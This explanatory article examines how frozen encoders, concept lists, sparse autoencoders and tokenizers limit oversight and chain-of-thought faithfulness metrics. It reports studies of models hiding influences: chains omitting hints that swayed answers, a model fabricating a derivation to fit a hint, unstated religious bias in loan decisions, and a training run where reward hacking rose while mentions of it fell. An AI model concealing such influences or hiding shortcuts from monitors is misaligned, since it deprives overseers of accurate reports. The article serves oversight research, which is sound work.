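# How fixed perception and representation layers limit oversight metrics

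## What does a fixed layer do to an oversight score?

An oversight metric is a score that people use to judge whether they can see and trust how an AI system reached its answer. Evaluators compute it from intermediate outputs, which are anything inspectable that the system produces between input and answer, such as a written reasoning step, a score for a named concept or an internal feature. Many of these outputs depend on a frozen component, a part of the system whose parameters or vocabulary stay fixed while engineers train or evaluate the rest. If that component discards information or leaves the model no way to express it, the metric falls, even if the model's account of its reasoning is as accurate as the component allows.

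Suppose a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and responds in text, describes a chart but omits a number printed in small type. The number may have influenced the model's answer even though the description leaves it out. Or the component that converts pixels into a numerical representation may have lost it, so the rest of the system could only have guessed it. A metric that counts missing numbers gives the same result in both cases.

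### Why evaluators look between input and answer

Language models often write a chain of thought, the reasoning text before the answer, and a faulty chain can still lead to a correct answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) treats this as the most important case because a monitor that can check only final answers passes every such chain. In that study, three models reached the correct answer in 65% of their attempts at physics problems. An answer-only check would pass all of those attempts, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

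People also want to contest and correct individual decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of melanoma, which many opaque models detect accurately from skin images. Clinicians hesitate to use these models when they can't check how the predictions are made. If the model first reports whether the lesion shows dots or streaks, a clinician can compare each report with the image and overrule any that are wrong.

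Oversight metrics turn this kind of inspection into a number. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a common test. The evaluator adds a hint to a question, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The evaluator then takes the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and counts how many chains of thought mention the hint. Across three small models and three question sets, at least 80% of those chains did not mention it.

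Such metrics also have other weaknesses. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited pairs of models so that both gave the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, one model would answer no because the capital is Berlin, and the other would answer no because it is London. A sound metric should rate a model's own reason above the other model's. All seven metrics they tested often failed to beat a random baseline. Correcting a score for a frozen component does not fix this.

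### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and the process that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the term this way and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but does not reflect how the model reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human ratings of an explanation's quality cannot measure its faithfulness.

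Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for measuring faithfulness in degrees rather than treating it as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates a reasoning process, so it loses information by definition, and a determined critic will always find an input where the two diverge. But a graded score is hard to interpret without knowing the highest reachable value, which a frozen component can put well below 100%.

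Completeness is the extent to which an explanation includes every factor that influenced the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give it a mathematical form for chains of thought. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. The chain is complete when

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0,

that is, when someone who already knows the chain learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. A hint that changes the answer without showing up in the chain breaks this condition. Jia and colleagues count completeness as one requirement of faithfulness, alongside sufficiency (the chain contains enough to determine the answer) and necessity (changing the chain changes the answer). *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* keeps the two apart: putting a distributed computation into sentences requires compression, so an account can omit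 a factor and still be accurate about what it includes. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise distinguishes faithfulness from what it calls coverage, whether the chain contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output.

The narrower usage of "faithful", which treats completeness as a separate property, suits frozen components better. A frozen component can cause an omission by itself, and whether that omission also counts as unfaithful depends on whether the model could have said more.

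### Four fixed components

**The vision encoder.** *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill et al., 2026) describes a vision-language model with three parts. An encoder turns each small patch of the image into a vector. A projector, usually a small network, converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the question. In the paper's experiments, the encoder (about 400 million parameters) and the language model (up to 743 billion) stayed frozen, and only the projector (about 50 million) was trained.

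The rest of the system cannot recover image information that the patch vectors fail to encode. The projector can lose more. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared images' nearest neighbors before and after projection and found that 40–60% of them changed.

Not every system has a frozen encoder. Most current models update the encoder and the language model together, as Lee and colleagues note, and some, such as Gemma 4 12B, have no separate encoder. A frozen encoder can also help. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained the same small language model with a frozen pretrained encoder and with none. Showing the model the image raised its accuracy on digits in answers about documents from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without it.

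*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) proposed a model that first predicts a set of named concepts and then answers from those predictions alone. In the standard form described in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), the model turns an image into a row of C values, each 1 or 0 depending on whether a concept such as wing color is present, and then computes the answer from that row.

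Anything in the image that no listed concept captures drops out. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) pointed out this risk soon after the design appeared. Skirzyński and colleagues count 312 concepts in the most popular dataset, which covers bird species, and 7 in each of two melanoma datasets. They say it is unclear whether the concept sets in use are complete. Some versions also stack one frozen part on another. A language model writes the list, and engineers then train a concept layer on top of a frozen image network.

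**The sparse autoencoder's dictionary.** Inside a neural network, each layer produces an activation, a long vector of numbers with no labels. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*,

a ≈ Dz + b,

where a is the activation, the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, b is a constant offset, and z holds the strength of each direction, with most entries zero. Each entry of the dictionary, with its strength, is a latent. Training minimizes the squared difference between a and its reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength in z, so accuracy competes with brevity.

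A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a short list of active latents. The part of the activation that their sum fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses as "dark matter". Another loss is harder to notice: Zhao points out that if two features always occur together in the training data, reconstruction alone gives no reliable way to separate them. Evaluators often use a ready-made dictionary, and they then accept its makers' choices of training data, size and sparsity. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), for example, released sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models at five sizes.

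A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains the usual method, byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token. New text goes through the same merges in the same order, so a given text always yields the same tokens.

Tokenizers normally preserve all of the text. In *Morpheus*, Şakar (2026) encoded and decoded 5,000 raw lines of Turkish with several tokenizers. Byte-level byte-pair encoding restored every line exactly. Two tokenizers that first clean up the text, for instance by turning a superscript ² into a 2, restored 98.7% of the lines, and WordPiece, which does not record whether a punctuation mark touched the word before it, restored 24.2%. Şakar attributes these losses to preprocessing, not to splitting the text into tokens.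 Even a lossless tokenizer fixes the units in which the model receives and produces text, which can affect results on tests about letters or digits.

### A small worked example

Suppose an image contains 10 facts relevant to a question. The encoder preserves 7 of them, and the model's reasoning states 5 of those 7 correctly. An evaluator who compares the reasoning with the image gives it 5/10, or 50%. The ceiling, the best score any method could reach with the information available, is 7/10. Relative to that ceiling, the model scored 5/7, or about 71%.

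Of the five missing facts, three never got past the encoder. Better training of the language model could recover at most the other two.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. If a second system's encoder preserves all 10 facts and its model states 6, its raw score is higher than the first system's (60% against 50%), but it states a smaller share of the facts its encoder preserved (60% against 71%). A buyer who wants images read correctly should prefer the second system, while someone studying how much models leave out of their reasoning should examine it more closely.

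Neither percentage measures faithfulness. The three facts that the encoder dropped could not have influenced the answer, so their absence does not reduce completeness as defined above. The two that survived may or may not have influenced the answer, and we cannot tell by counting facts.

The figure of 71% also rests on two assumptions. One is that the encoder preserved 7 facts. Evaluators need to check this separately, for example by testing the encoder's output directly, because they can't tell from a poor score alone where the information was lost. Lee and colleagues had a system that scored 26.2% on a task of matching points between images. When they trained the projector further on 1,000 examples and left the encoder and the language model unchanged, the score rose to 56.4%, so the frozen encoder was not what had kept the score at 26.2%.

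The other assumption is that the model did not guess. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images, the same system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. The floor is the score a model can reach using simple information, without the computation under test, and the headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. If the wording of the question had revealed 2 of the 5 facts in the example, the floor would be 2 and the headroom would be 7 − 2 = 5. The model would then have earned 3 of those 5, or 60%.

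### Where the component sits

A lost fact means different things for oversight depending on where it is lost. If the limit comes before the decision, the fact can affect neither the model's answer nor its report. If the limit is on reporting, the fact is available for the decision, but the report's format or vocabulary cannot express it. If the limit is in the evaluator's tool, the model holds or states the fact, but the tool cannot detect it.

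| Component | Position | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Before the decision | Image details absent from the patch vectors |
| Concept list | Before the decision if the model answers only from the concepts; on the reporting path if the list merely describes the decision | Anything the list does not name |
| Sparse autoencoder | Evaluator's tool | Reconstruction error, and concepts without a latent of their own |
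| Tokenizer | Before the decision for input; on the reporting path for output | Normally none |

A limit on reporting is the most worrying of these for an overseer because a factor can influence the answer without being reported. A limit before the decision makes the answer less reliable but doesn't hide any influence on it.

Although the table includes the vision encoder, not every visual error comes from it. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could transcribe grids. It also used probes, which are small models trained to predict a quantity from another model's internal activations, to check what grid information the encoders retained. The encoders retained substantially more of the grid than the models' written answers showed.

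A concept list meant to limit a model's decision can unintentionally end up limiting only the report. In what Park calls a hard model, the final step receives only ones and zeros, so the list limits both the decision and the report. A soft model passes on probabilities instead. When engineers train a soft model end to end, the exact probabilities can come to carry information about the answer beyond whether each concept is present, a problem known as leakage. The decision then uses information that no concept on the list names, so the list limits only what can be reported.

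A sparse autoencoder normally sits outside the system, and the model computes its answer from the original activation. But if a researcher runs the model on the reconstruction, the reconstruction error limits the information the model can use to decide. In the normal arrangement, failing to find a concept in the autoencoder's dictionary is weak evidence about the model because, as Zhao warns, the layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset may have been wrong for that concept.

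A language model used as a judge is also part of the evaluator's equipment, and it can fail even when it has all the relevant material. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer for 59 security tasks. For one of the models under review, the jury's verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. Two human reviewers rejected the claim because the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

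## When is an omission unfaithful, and when could the model not have said more?

In the worked example above, the model left out two facts that its encoder had preserved. Each omission counts against the model's faithfulness only if the fact influenced the answer and the model had some way to state it.

Evaluators can test whether a factor influenced the answer by changing only that factor in the input and seeing whether the answer changes. To test whether the model could have expressed the factor, they can look for a case where the same model, writing in the same format, stated a factor of that kind.

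When the encoder loses a small number printed on a chart, a model that doesn't mention the number has left out nothing that mattered to its answer. But if the model writes that the chart shows 4.2%, the encoder's loss of the number is no excuse. The figure must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from what such charts usually show, and the model has presented a guess as something it read from the chart.

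A limit on reporting can prevent a model from disclosing a factor that affected its decision. Suppose a model must explain loan decisions by ticking items on a fixed list, and an applicant's postcode, which is not on the list, changes the decision. Every tick can be accurate, so the model has not misreported anything, but the overseer still doesn't know about the postcode. Only a longer list would fix that. If the explanation does mention the postcode but the evaluator's tool misses it, the model hasn't omitted anything.

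When the encoder loses a fact, the model's failure to mention it is excusable only if the fact could not have reached the answer another way. A number missing from the encoder's output may also appear in the question or a caption, or the language model may have memorized it in training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, raise the same problem for tests that delete a step from a chain of thought, because the model may rebuild the missing information from its parameters. Changing the number only in the image therefore tests only whether it affects the answer through the encoder.

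### The hint test

The hint test described earlier is the most common way to look for unfaithful omissions in written reasoning. In Zaman and Srivastava's version, the model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The evaluator then picks one of the other options at random and asks again with a hint pointing to it. If the model switches to that option, a second language model judges whether the new chain of thought mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the chain of thought counts as unfaithful.

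Besides the professor's opinion, the hints included one in the prompt's metadata and a visual one. In the visual hint, black squares marked the right option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question. The share given earlier was at least 80% for every type of hint, and nearly all cases with metadata or black-square hints counted as unfaithful.

Keeping only the answers that switch to the hinted option roughly establishes that the hint influenced them. The test does not check whether the model could have expressed the hint, although English has words for all three kinds of hint.

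The judge's labels on individual chains are unreliable. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%, so most of the mentions it reported were false alarms and it missed more than two-thirds of the real ones. These errors largely cancel in the total, so the headline rate is roughly right if the labelled sample is typical. The true number of mentions would then be about 1.16 times the number reported (0.36/0.31), and a reported rate of 20% would mean a true rate of about 23%.

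### Did the chain matter to the answer?

Zaman and Srivastava put the flagged chains through two more tests. In the filler-token test, the evaluator replaces the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain contributed to the original answer and counts as faithful. By this standard, more than 20% of the flagged chains were faithful in many settings. The share was 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares and reached 72% in two larger models.

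Tutek and colleagues developed the unlearning test. Deleting a step from the text doesn't remove the underlying knowledge from the model, so they edit the parameters. They split the chain of thought into sentences and, for each sentence, train a copy of the model to assign that sentence a lower probability. They then ask each copy the question again without a chain of thought. If at least one copy gives a different answer, the chain counts as faithful.

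They also check that the edits are narrow. Edited copies of Llama-3-8B gave the same answers as the original on 96–98% of held-out questions, and their scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, stayed within 0.1 points of the original's 63.9.

Zaman and Srivastava could test a flagged chain this way only when the model gave the same answer with and without it. At least half of the Llama-3.2-3B chains they could test passed, for every hint and question set. Gemma-3-4b-it showed the reverse pattern, doing better on filler tokens and worse on unlearning.

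Tutek and colleagues treat the unlearning score as a lower bound on the share of faithful chains. If no edit changes the answer, the chain may be unfaithful, but the edits may also have missed where the model stores the information, or the model may have had several valid routes to the answer and used another when one was removed. A score of 50% therefore means that at least half of the chains are faithful in this sense, and the rest are undecided.

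Even that bound assumes that the answer changes because the model lost the targeted step. If each edit independently had a 2% chance of flipping the answer by accident, a chain of ten sentences would have an 18% chance of passing for that reason alone.

Both tests measure whether the chain affected the answer. A chain can have a large effect on the answer and still omit the hint that shaped it, so neither test shows that the omitted hint was harmless.

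### Do more samples excuse the silence?

Zaman and Srivastava's main argument for incompleteness rests on resampling. They reason that if a chain omits the hint only because a short text has to leave things out, other chains for the same question should sometimes include it. If the model is misrepresenting its reasoning, sampling more chains should not make the hint appear.

They generated 128 chains per question. Let n be the number of chains whose answer moved to the hinted option, and c the number of those that mention the hint. Then

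faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. This is the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen chains mentions the hint. With n = 10 and c = 2, a single chain gives 0.2. For five chains, C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 56/252 ≈ 0.22, so faithful@5 is about 0.78.

Under the professor hint, gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. Under the metadata and black-square hints, more samples made little difference for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness.

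The rise is weak evidence for that conclusion, because faithful@k cannot fall as k grows. If every chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, faithful@16 would be about 0.89, so random mentions of the hint would produce much the same result.

Zaman and Srivastava reply to this objection that random mentions would give similar growth for all hint types, apart from differences in the base rate. But those differences alone can make one curve steep and another flat. At a base rate of 0.1% per chain, for example, faithful@16 is below 0.02.

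They also suggest tight token limits as a cause of the omissions. Resampling sixteen chains of ordinary length does not test this, because no single chain gets more tokens. There is also some evidence against this explanation. According to 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), a Japanese science explainer, Anthropic's 2025 hint study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains were on average about 1.4 times as long when they left out the hint as when they mentioned it.

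Resampling does show that the model could have mentioned the professor, since it did so in other chains about the same question. Because the hint also changed the answer, the silent chains are harder to excuse. These chains can fairly be called incomplete, but under the two-part criterion that doesn't make the omission faithful.

The flat curves are more ambiguous, because the small models may be unable to report that a pattern of squares influenced them, or they may be able to but almost never do. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger model trained to reason at length, faithful@k rose for all three hint types, though less steeply for metadata and black squares. So neither the language nor the format prevents a model from mentioning these hints.

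### Hints that work through the chain

A hint can reach the answer directly or by changing what the model writes on the way there. Zaman and Srivastava separate these routes with causal mediation analysis, which mixes prompts and chains from different runs. Write p(prompt, chain) for the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original chain) − p(original prompt, original chain)

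indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted chain) − p(original prompt, original chain),

where the hinted chain is the one that the model wrote after seeing the hint, without mentioning it. Suppose the probability starts at 10%. If adding the hint to the prompt raises it to 30%, and swapping in the hinted chain instead raises it to 35%, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect 25.

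Under the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect for metadata, while the indirect effect was usually larger for black squares.

This is good evidence that the model didn't just add the chains after settling on an answer. It is less reassuring for an overseer, who sees an argument that did influence the model but doesn't see that a hint had slanted the argument.

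The three requirements introduced earlier help to sort these cases. Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after reading only the chain. They measure completeness by blocking the answer's access to the prompt and seeing how far the model's predictions shift, and necessity by blocking its access to the chain instead. A chain written to justify a choice already made can be sufficient without being necessary, and a necessary chain can still omit something important from the prompt.

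Their formula for completeness, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, detects a hint that bypasses the chain but misses one that works entirely by slanting the chain. In the second case, anyone who has the chain learns nothing more about the answer from the prompt, so the condition holds even if the chain never mentions the hint. An evaluator who wants every influence named also needs a hint test.

As the worked example showed, a fact that the encoder dropped doesn't lower completeness. But the formula counts a factor that the format couldn't express the same way as one that the model could have expressed but left out.

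The practical measures also vary in quality. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. A panel of judge models found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The necessity measure that blocks access to the chain of thought ranked the two models in the wrong order. The blocking measure of completeness became hard to interpret when a model was almost certain of its answer. Gradient-based measures, which track how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and the chain, ranked the models correctly.

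### The case against excusing omissions

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite side in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They accept that a chain need not state every internal computation, but they require it to identify all the causally important factors. They treat completeness as part of faithfulness, so a chain that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful by their definition. Their disagreement with Zaman and Srivastava is therefore partly about what "faithful" means.

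Barez and colleagues acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning was faithful. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did.

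Some of their cases go beyond omission. In one, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. It had invented an intermediate value to fit, which a lack of space cannot explain.

Another case is harder to classify. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining calculation with something like a lookup table, but when researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school. Barez and colleagues attribute this mismatch to models running many computations in parallel, while a text can follow only one line at a time. They class such accounts as lossy rather than false. The model may well have had no access to how it adds, which would excuse giving no explanation but, as with the number lost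 from the chart, does not excuse a confident description.

Hint tests are open to the criticism that planted hints are artificial. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for unmentioned influences in more ordinary tasks: screening job applicants, approving loans and admitting students. A language model read 30 of the inputs for each task and proposed factors that might matter. The researchers then produced two versions of each application, with and without the factor, and counted the decisions that changed in each direction. They called a factor an unverbalized bias if it had a statistically significant effect and the model being tested cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Dismissing the factor as irrelevant counted as citing it, but merely repeating it from the application did not.

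In the loan task, one added sentence about religion affected Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one but as outweighed by good credit in the other.

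This case meets both parts of the criterion. Religion influenced the decisions, and the 12.4% shows that the model could cite it and that no fixed vocabulary prevented this.

The evidence shows influence across 2,500 applications, but it doesn't identify which explanations were unfaithful, because some individual decisions may have changed by chance. For about a third of the biases found across all the tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the effect includes zero. The results exclude many other factors because the models cited them.

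In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, with nothing added to the prompts. One pair asked whether the Ajay River lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Models sometimes answered no to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time. By a strict definition, this happened in 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

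Chain length had almost no correlation with these failures (r = 0.009). Raising Claude's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens made them slightly more common, because the model made up reasons on some questions it had declined to answer with the smaller budget.

The researchers discuss a more innocent explanation, that changing the order of a question may change which facts the model recalls. Each chain could then be a faithful account of the facts the model used, even though the two contradict each other. Against this, they found that before a model began to reason, probes could partly predict its lean towards yes or no. They do not claim to have settled whether the lean or the argument came first.

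### When training teaches a model to say less

In one case from Google, an omission rate rose with no change in what the model could express. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

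Google tracked reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model mentioned 88.8% of its shortcuts before training and 63.6% after. Training changed its weights but not the words available to it. The earlier figure shows that its reasoning could disclose more than 63.6%, but an evaluator who saw only the trained model might mistake 63.6% for the maximum.

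In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the decline came from direct pressure on the reasoning, rather than from the later shortcuts being of a different kind and harder to describe.

Ordinary progress may have the same effect. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and their ability to control what their written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some changes of architecture strengthen the first ability, so models can do more of the work outside the chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can strengthen the second, which makes it easier for a model to leave out something it could have stated. Both abilities are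 imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together they suggest that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

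## How is the highest attainable score estimated?

In the worked example at the start, the encoder was assumed to preserve 7 of 10 facts. In practice, evaluators have to estimate such a number, starting from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory.

Mutual information, written I(T; Z), measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about T. Let T be the fact in question, X the input, Z the frozen component's output, and R anything that the rest of the system computes from Z, such as a reasoning step. Then

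I(T; R) ≤ I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; X).

Processing can lose information about the target T but cannot add any. This holds if R depends on T only through Z, as *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains. A vision-language model usually breaks this condition because its language model also reads the question, which may hint at the target. Counting the question Q as part of the available information restores the condition and gives I(T; R) ≤ I(T; Z, Q). Facts memorized in training need no extra term because they are part of the function that turns Z and Q into R.

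### A ceiling one can count

Suppose there are 10 equally likely classes. A frozen layer gives classes 1 and 2 the same output, gives classes 3 and 4 another shared output, and gives each of the other six an output of its own. Later components can only guess within a merged pair, so

ceiling = 6/10 × 1 + 4/10 × 1/2 = 80%.

The accuracy ceiling is the probability of the most likely class given the layer's output, averaged over outputs. When the classes are equally likely and every example of a class produces the same output, the ceiling equals the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of classes, here 8/10. A system that scores 72% has reached nine-tenths of this ceiling, and further training of its later parts cannot raise its score above 80%.

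This ceiling includes lucky guesses, because a system can reach it only by guessing one member of each merged pair. A system that replied "class 1 or class 2" would accurately report the information it had, but would score only 60% on an exact-match metric. A system can therefore raise its score towards the ceiling by presenting guesses as readings, which the previous section counted as unfaithful. If the metric accepted either member of a merged pair, the ceiling would be 100%.

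### Fano's inequality

Often nobody can list which inputs a layer merges. Fano's inequality then gives a bound from the amount of information alone. With M classes and an error rate p,

H(T | R) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(M − 1),

where H(T | R) is the uncertainty about T that remains once R is known, in bits, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Scarlett and Cevher explain it as two questions. The first is whether the system's answer is right, which carries h(p) bits of uncertainty. If it is wrong, the second is which of the other M − 1 classes is correct. By the data-processing inequality, H(T | R) is at least H(T | Z), so any uncertainty that the frozen layer leaves forces some error on everything after it. For equally likely classes there is a simpler and weaker form:

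p ≥ 1 − (I(T; Z) + 1) / log₂ M.

In the ten-class case, the layer leaves one bit of uncertainty 40% of the time, so H(T | Z) = 0.4. Fano's inequality then gives a minimum error rate of 4.4%, which caps accuracy at 95.6%, although the true ceiling is 80%. The simpler form of the inequality gives a negative minimum error rate, so it doesn't limit accuracy.

*Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) writes Fano's inequality as a maximum, which explains the slack in the bound. The right-hand side is the largest uncertainty possible at a given error rate, and a system reaches it when its errors are spread evenly over all the wrong classes. Merged pairs concentrate the same 0.4 bits of uncertainty between two candidates at a time, which reduces accuracy far more.

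The cap from the simpler form can be far above the real one. For a layer with seven yes-or-no outputs and 1,000 equally likely classes, the simpler form caps accuracy at about 80%. But seven such outputs can form only 128 combinations, so a classifier that relies on them can predict at most 128 of the 1,000 classes, and the real cap is 12.8%. When a layer's outputs are discrete, evaluators should count the possible combinations.

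### Information that is present but hard to read

Counting does not work for most neural encoders, because their outputs are vectors of real numbers and two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same vector. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on its context. If every vector is unique, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so they carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. By the same reasoning, a chart's small print may survive in the later decimal places of an image encoder's output. The strict ceiling for such an encoder is therefore the same as the ceiling for its input, and knowing it has no practical use.

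Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a quantity that fits the practical question better. Their example is an intercepted message in code. With unlimited computation one could decrypt it, so it has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but a reader without the key learns nothing from it. Their definition therefore fixes a family V of predictors that the reader may use:

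I_V(Z → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | Z).

Here H_V(T | Z) is the lowest average log loss (a penalty for giving the true answer a low probability) that any predictor in V achieves given Z, and H_V(T) is the lowest without Z. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for.

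Usable information can grow from one layer to the next even when the total information about the target stays the same. Suppose a layer outputs two random bits and the target is whether they match. The two bits determine the target, so the total information is one bit. But a logistic regression on them can do no better than assign 50% to each answer, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer computes the match and outputs it as a single number, the same kind of regression predicts the target perfectly, and the usable information rises to one bit.

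Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) says it is not, because a feature only makes existing information more usable. They disagree only about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and usable information is a different quantity that does not obey it.

A more substantive dispute concerns what probes are for. Pimentel and colleagues doubted that probing for linguistic properties is well grounded, because BERT's representation of a sentence has as much mutual information with those properties as the sentence itself. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) replied that measuring mutual information was never the goal. Giving every sentence its own integer would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does, but the integers would clearly be less useful than BERT's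 representations.

For a frozen layer, the family V should resemble whatever reads the layer in the real system. A linear probe is a poor substitute for a language model with billions of parameters. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes the target in a highly nonlinear way can hold a lot of information but little that is usable. The data-processing inequality provides a check on the probe. If a probe on a later layer scores higher than the probe on the frozen layer, and no other input carries the fact, the information must have passed through the frozen layer. The first probe was therefore too weak, and the estimated ceiling must rise to at least the later score.

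### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The opening example also subtracted a floor for what simple information gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts floor and ceiling into one formula. Let T be the target of a probe, X the full input, and O some simpler information contained in X. Then

floor F = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling C = 1 − E[Var(T | X)] / Var(T)

headroom Δ = C − F

normalized score U = (R² − F) / (C − F),

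where Var(T | O) is the variance in T that remains once O is known, E is the average over cases, and R² is the probe's score on held-out data. F is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O, and C is the best from X. No probe of the model's hidden state can exceed C in the long run, because the hidden state is itself computed from X and the best possible prediction from X sets the limit. A probe can score below F, and U is then negative.

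Garg tested the method on small transformers, the largest with about 794,000 parameters, trained on artificial meta-analyses. In each one, 32 studies estimate the same effect. Their results differ partly because of sampling error, whose variance σᵢ² each study reports, and partly because of real differences between the studies, whose variance τ² is not given to the model. The proper weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so to weight the studies well, a model has to infer τ² from the spread of the reported effects.

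The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The simple information O was the reported sampling variances, and the full input added the reported effects. Garg designed the process that generated the data, so numerical integration gave the exact floor and ceiling.

Garg then tested the trained models on data in which sampling error made up a median of 0.71 of a study's variance, up from 0.31. The results for the largest model follow.

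| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Normalized score | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The unfamiliar data were less informative, but the model still captured about the same share of the information available in them. The first row alone would wrongly suggest that the model's representation had broken down on these data. The small rise in the normalized score is within the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.08), so it is best read as no change.

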